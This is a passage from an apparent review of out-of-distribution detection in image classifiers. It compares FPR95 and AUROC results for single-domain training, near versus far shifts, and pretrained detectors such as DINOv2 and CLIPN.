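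The number of classes also affects the comparison. Liu and Qin used NCI with a DenseNet and obtained an average FPR95 of 15.3% on four far sets for CIFAR-10 but 42.6% for CIFAR-100. The single-domain average of 44.8% is much worse than the CIFAR-10 result but close to the CIFAR-100 one.

Zhang and colleagues found that, on varied photographs, far images were often much easier to detect than near ones. The order was reversed for the satellite network with the maximum softmax probability, which had an FPR95 of 41.3% for new types of land and 49.8% for new domains. It was also reversed for the colon network with ReAct, which had an FPR95 of 39.0% for new tissue types and 61.2% for new domains. The colon detector did better on unfamiliar tissue than on unrelated photographs, so it is missing something about the domain.

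None of these studies trained the same architecture on one domain and on several while keeping the number of classes and images equal. Such a comparison would show how much of the difference comes from training on a single domain.

### Does pretraining avoid the problem?

Starting from a pretrained network does not prevent the failure. The ordinary ResNet-50 networks in both single-domain studies started from ImageNet weights. Yang and colleagues also compared the same DINOv2 architecture with and without fine-tuning on a single domain. With the nearest-neighbour score, fine-tuning raised average FPR95 for new domains from 0.9% to 25.4% but lowered it for new classes from 79.7% to 61.9%. This comparison gives stronger evidence than the theorem does that narrow training can damage detection of new domains, because the network starts with the relevant information.

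Frozen features avoid this damage, but the test may overstate their performance. DINOv2's training images were so varied that they may have included images from the supposedly new domains. Yang and colleagues address this concern by testing colon tissue against chest X-rays, which they consider unseen, and report an FPR95 of 0.1%. This pair is too easy to settle the question, since the fine-tuned ResNet-50 reached 3.3% using only the maximum softmax probability.

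Pretraining helps detect new classes when it has taught the relevant distinctions. Yang, Yu and Desell tested CLIPN, a detector pretrained on images with captions. Its best AUROC was 84.9% for new foods and 81.1% for new car models. Both were higher than the AUROC obtained from the maximum softmax probability of a network trained on the known classes. The pretraining captions often named the make and model of a car. For new facial expressions, CLIPN reached at most 58.7%, compared with 70.8% for the network trained on the known classes. The captions used words such as "angry", but sometimes for pictures without a face, such as one of an angry fist.
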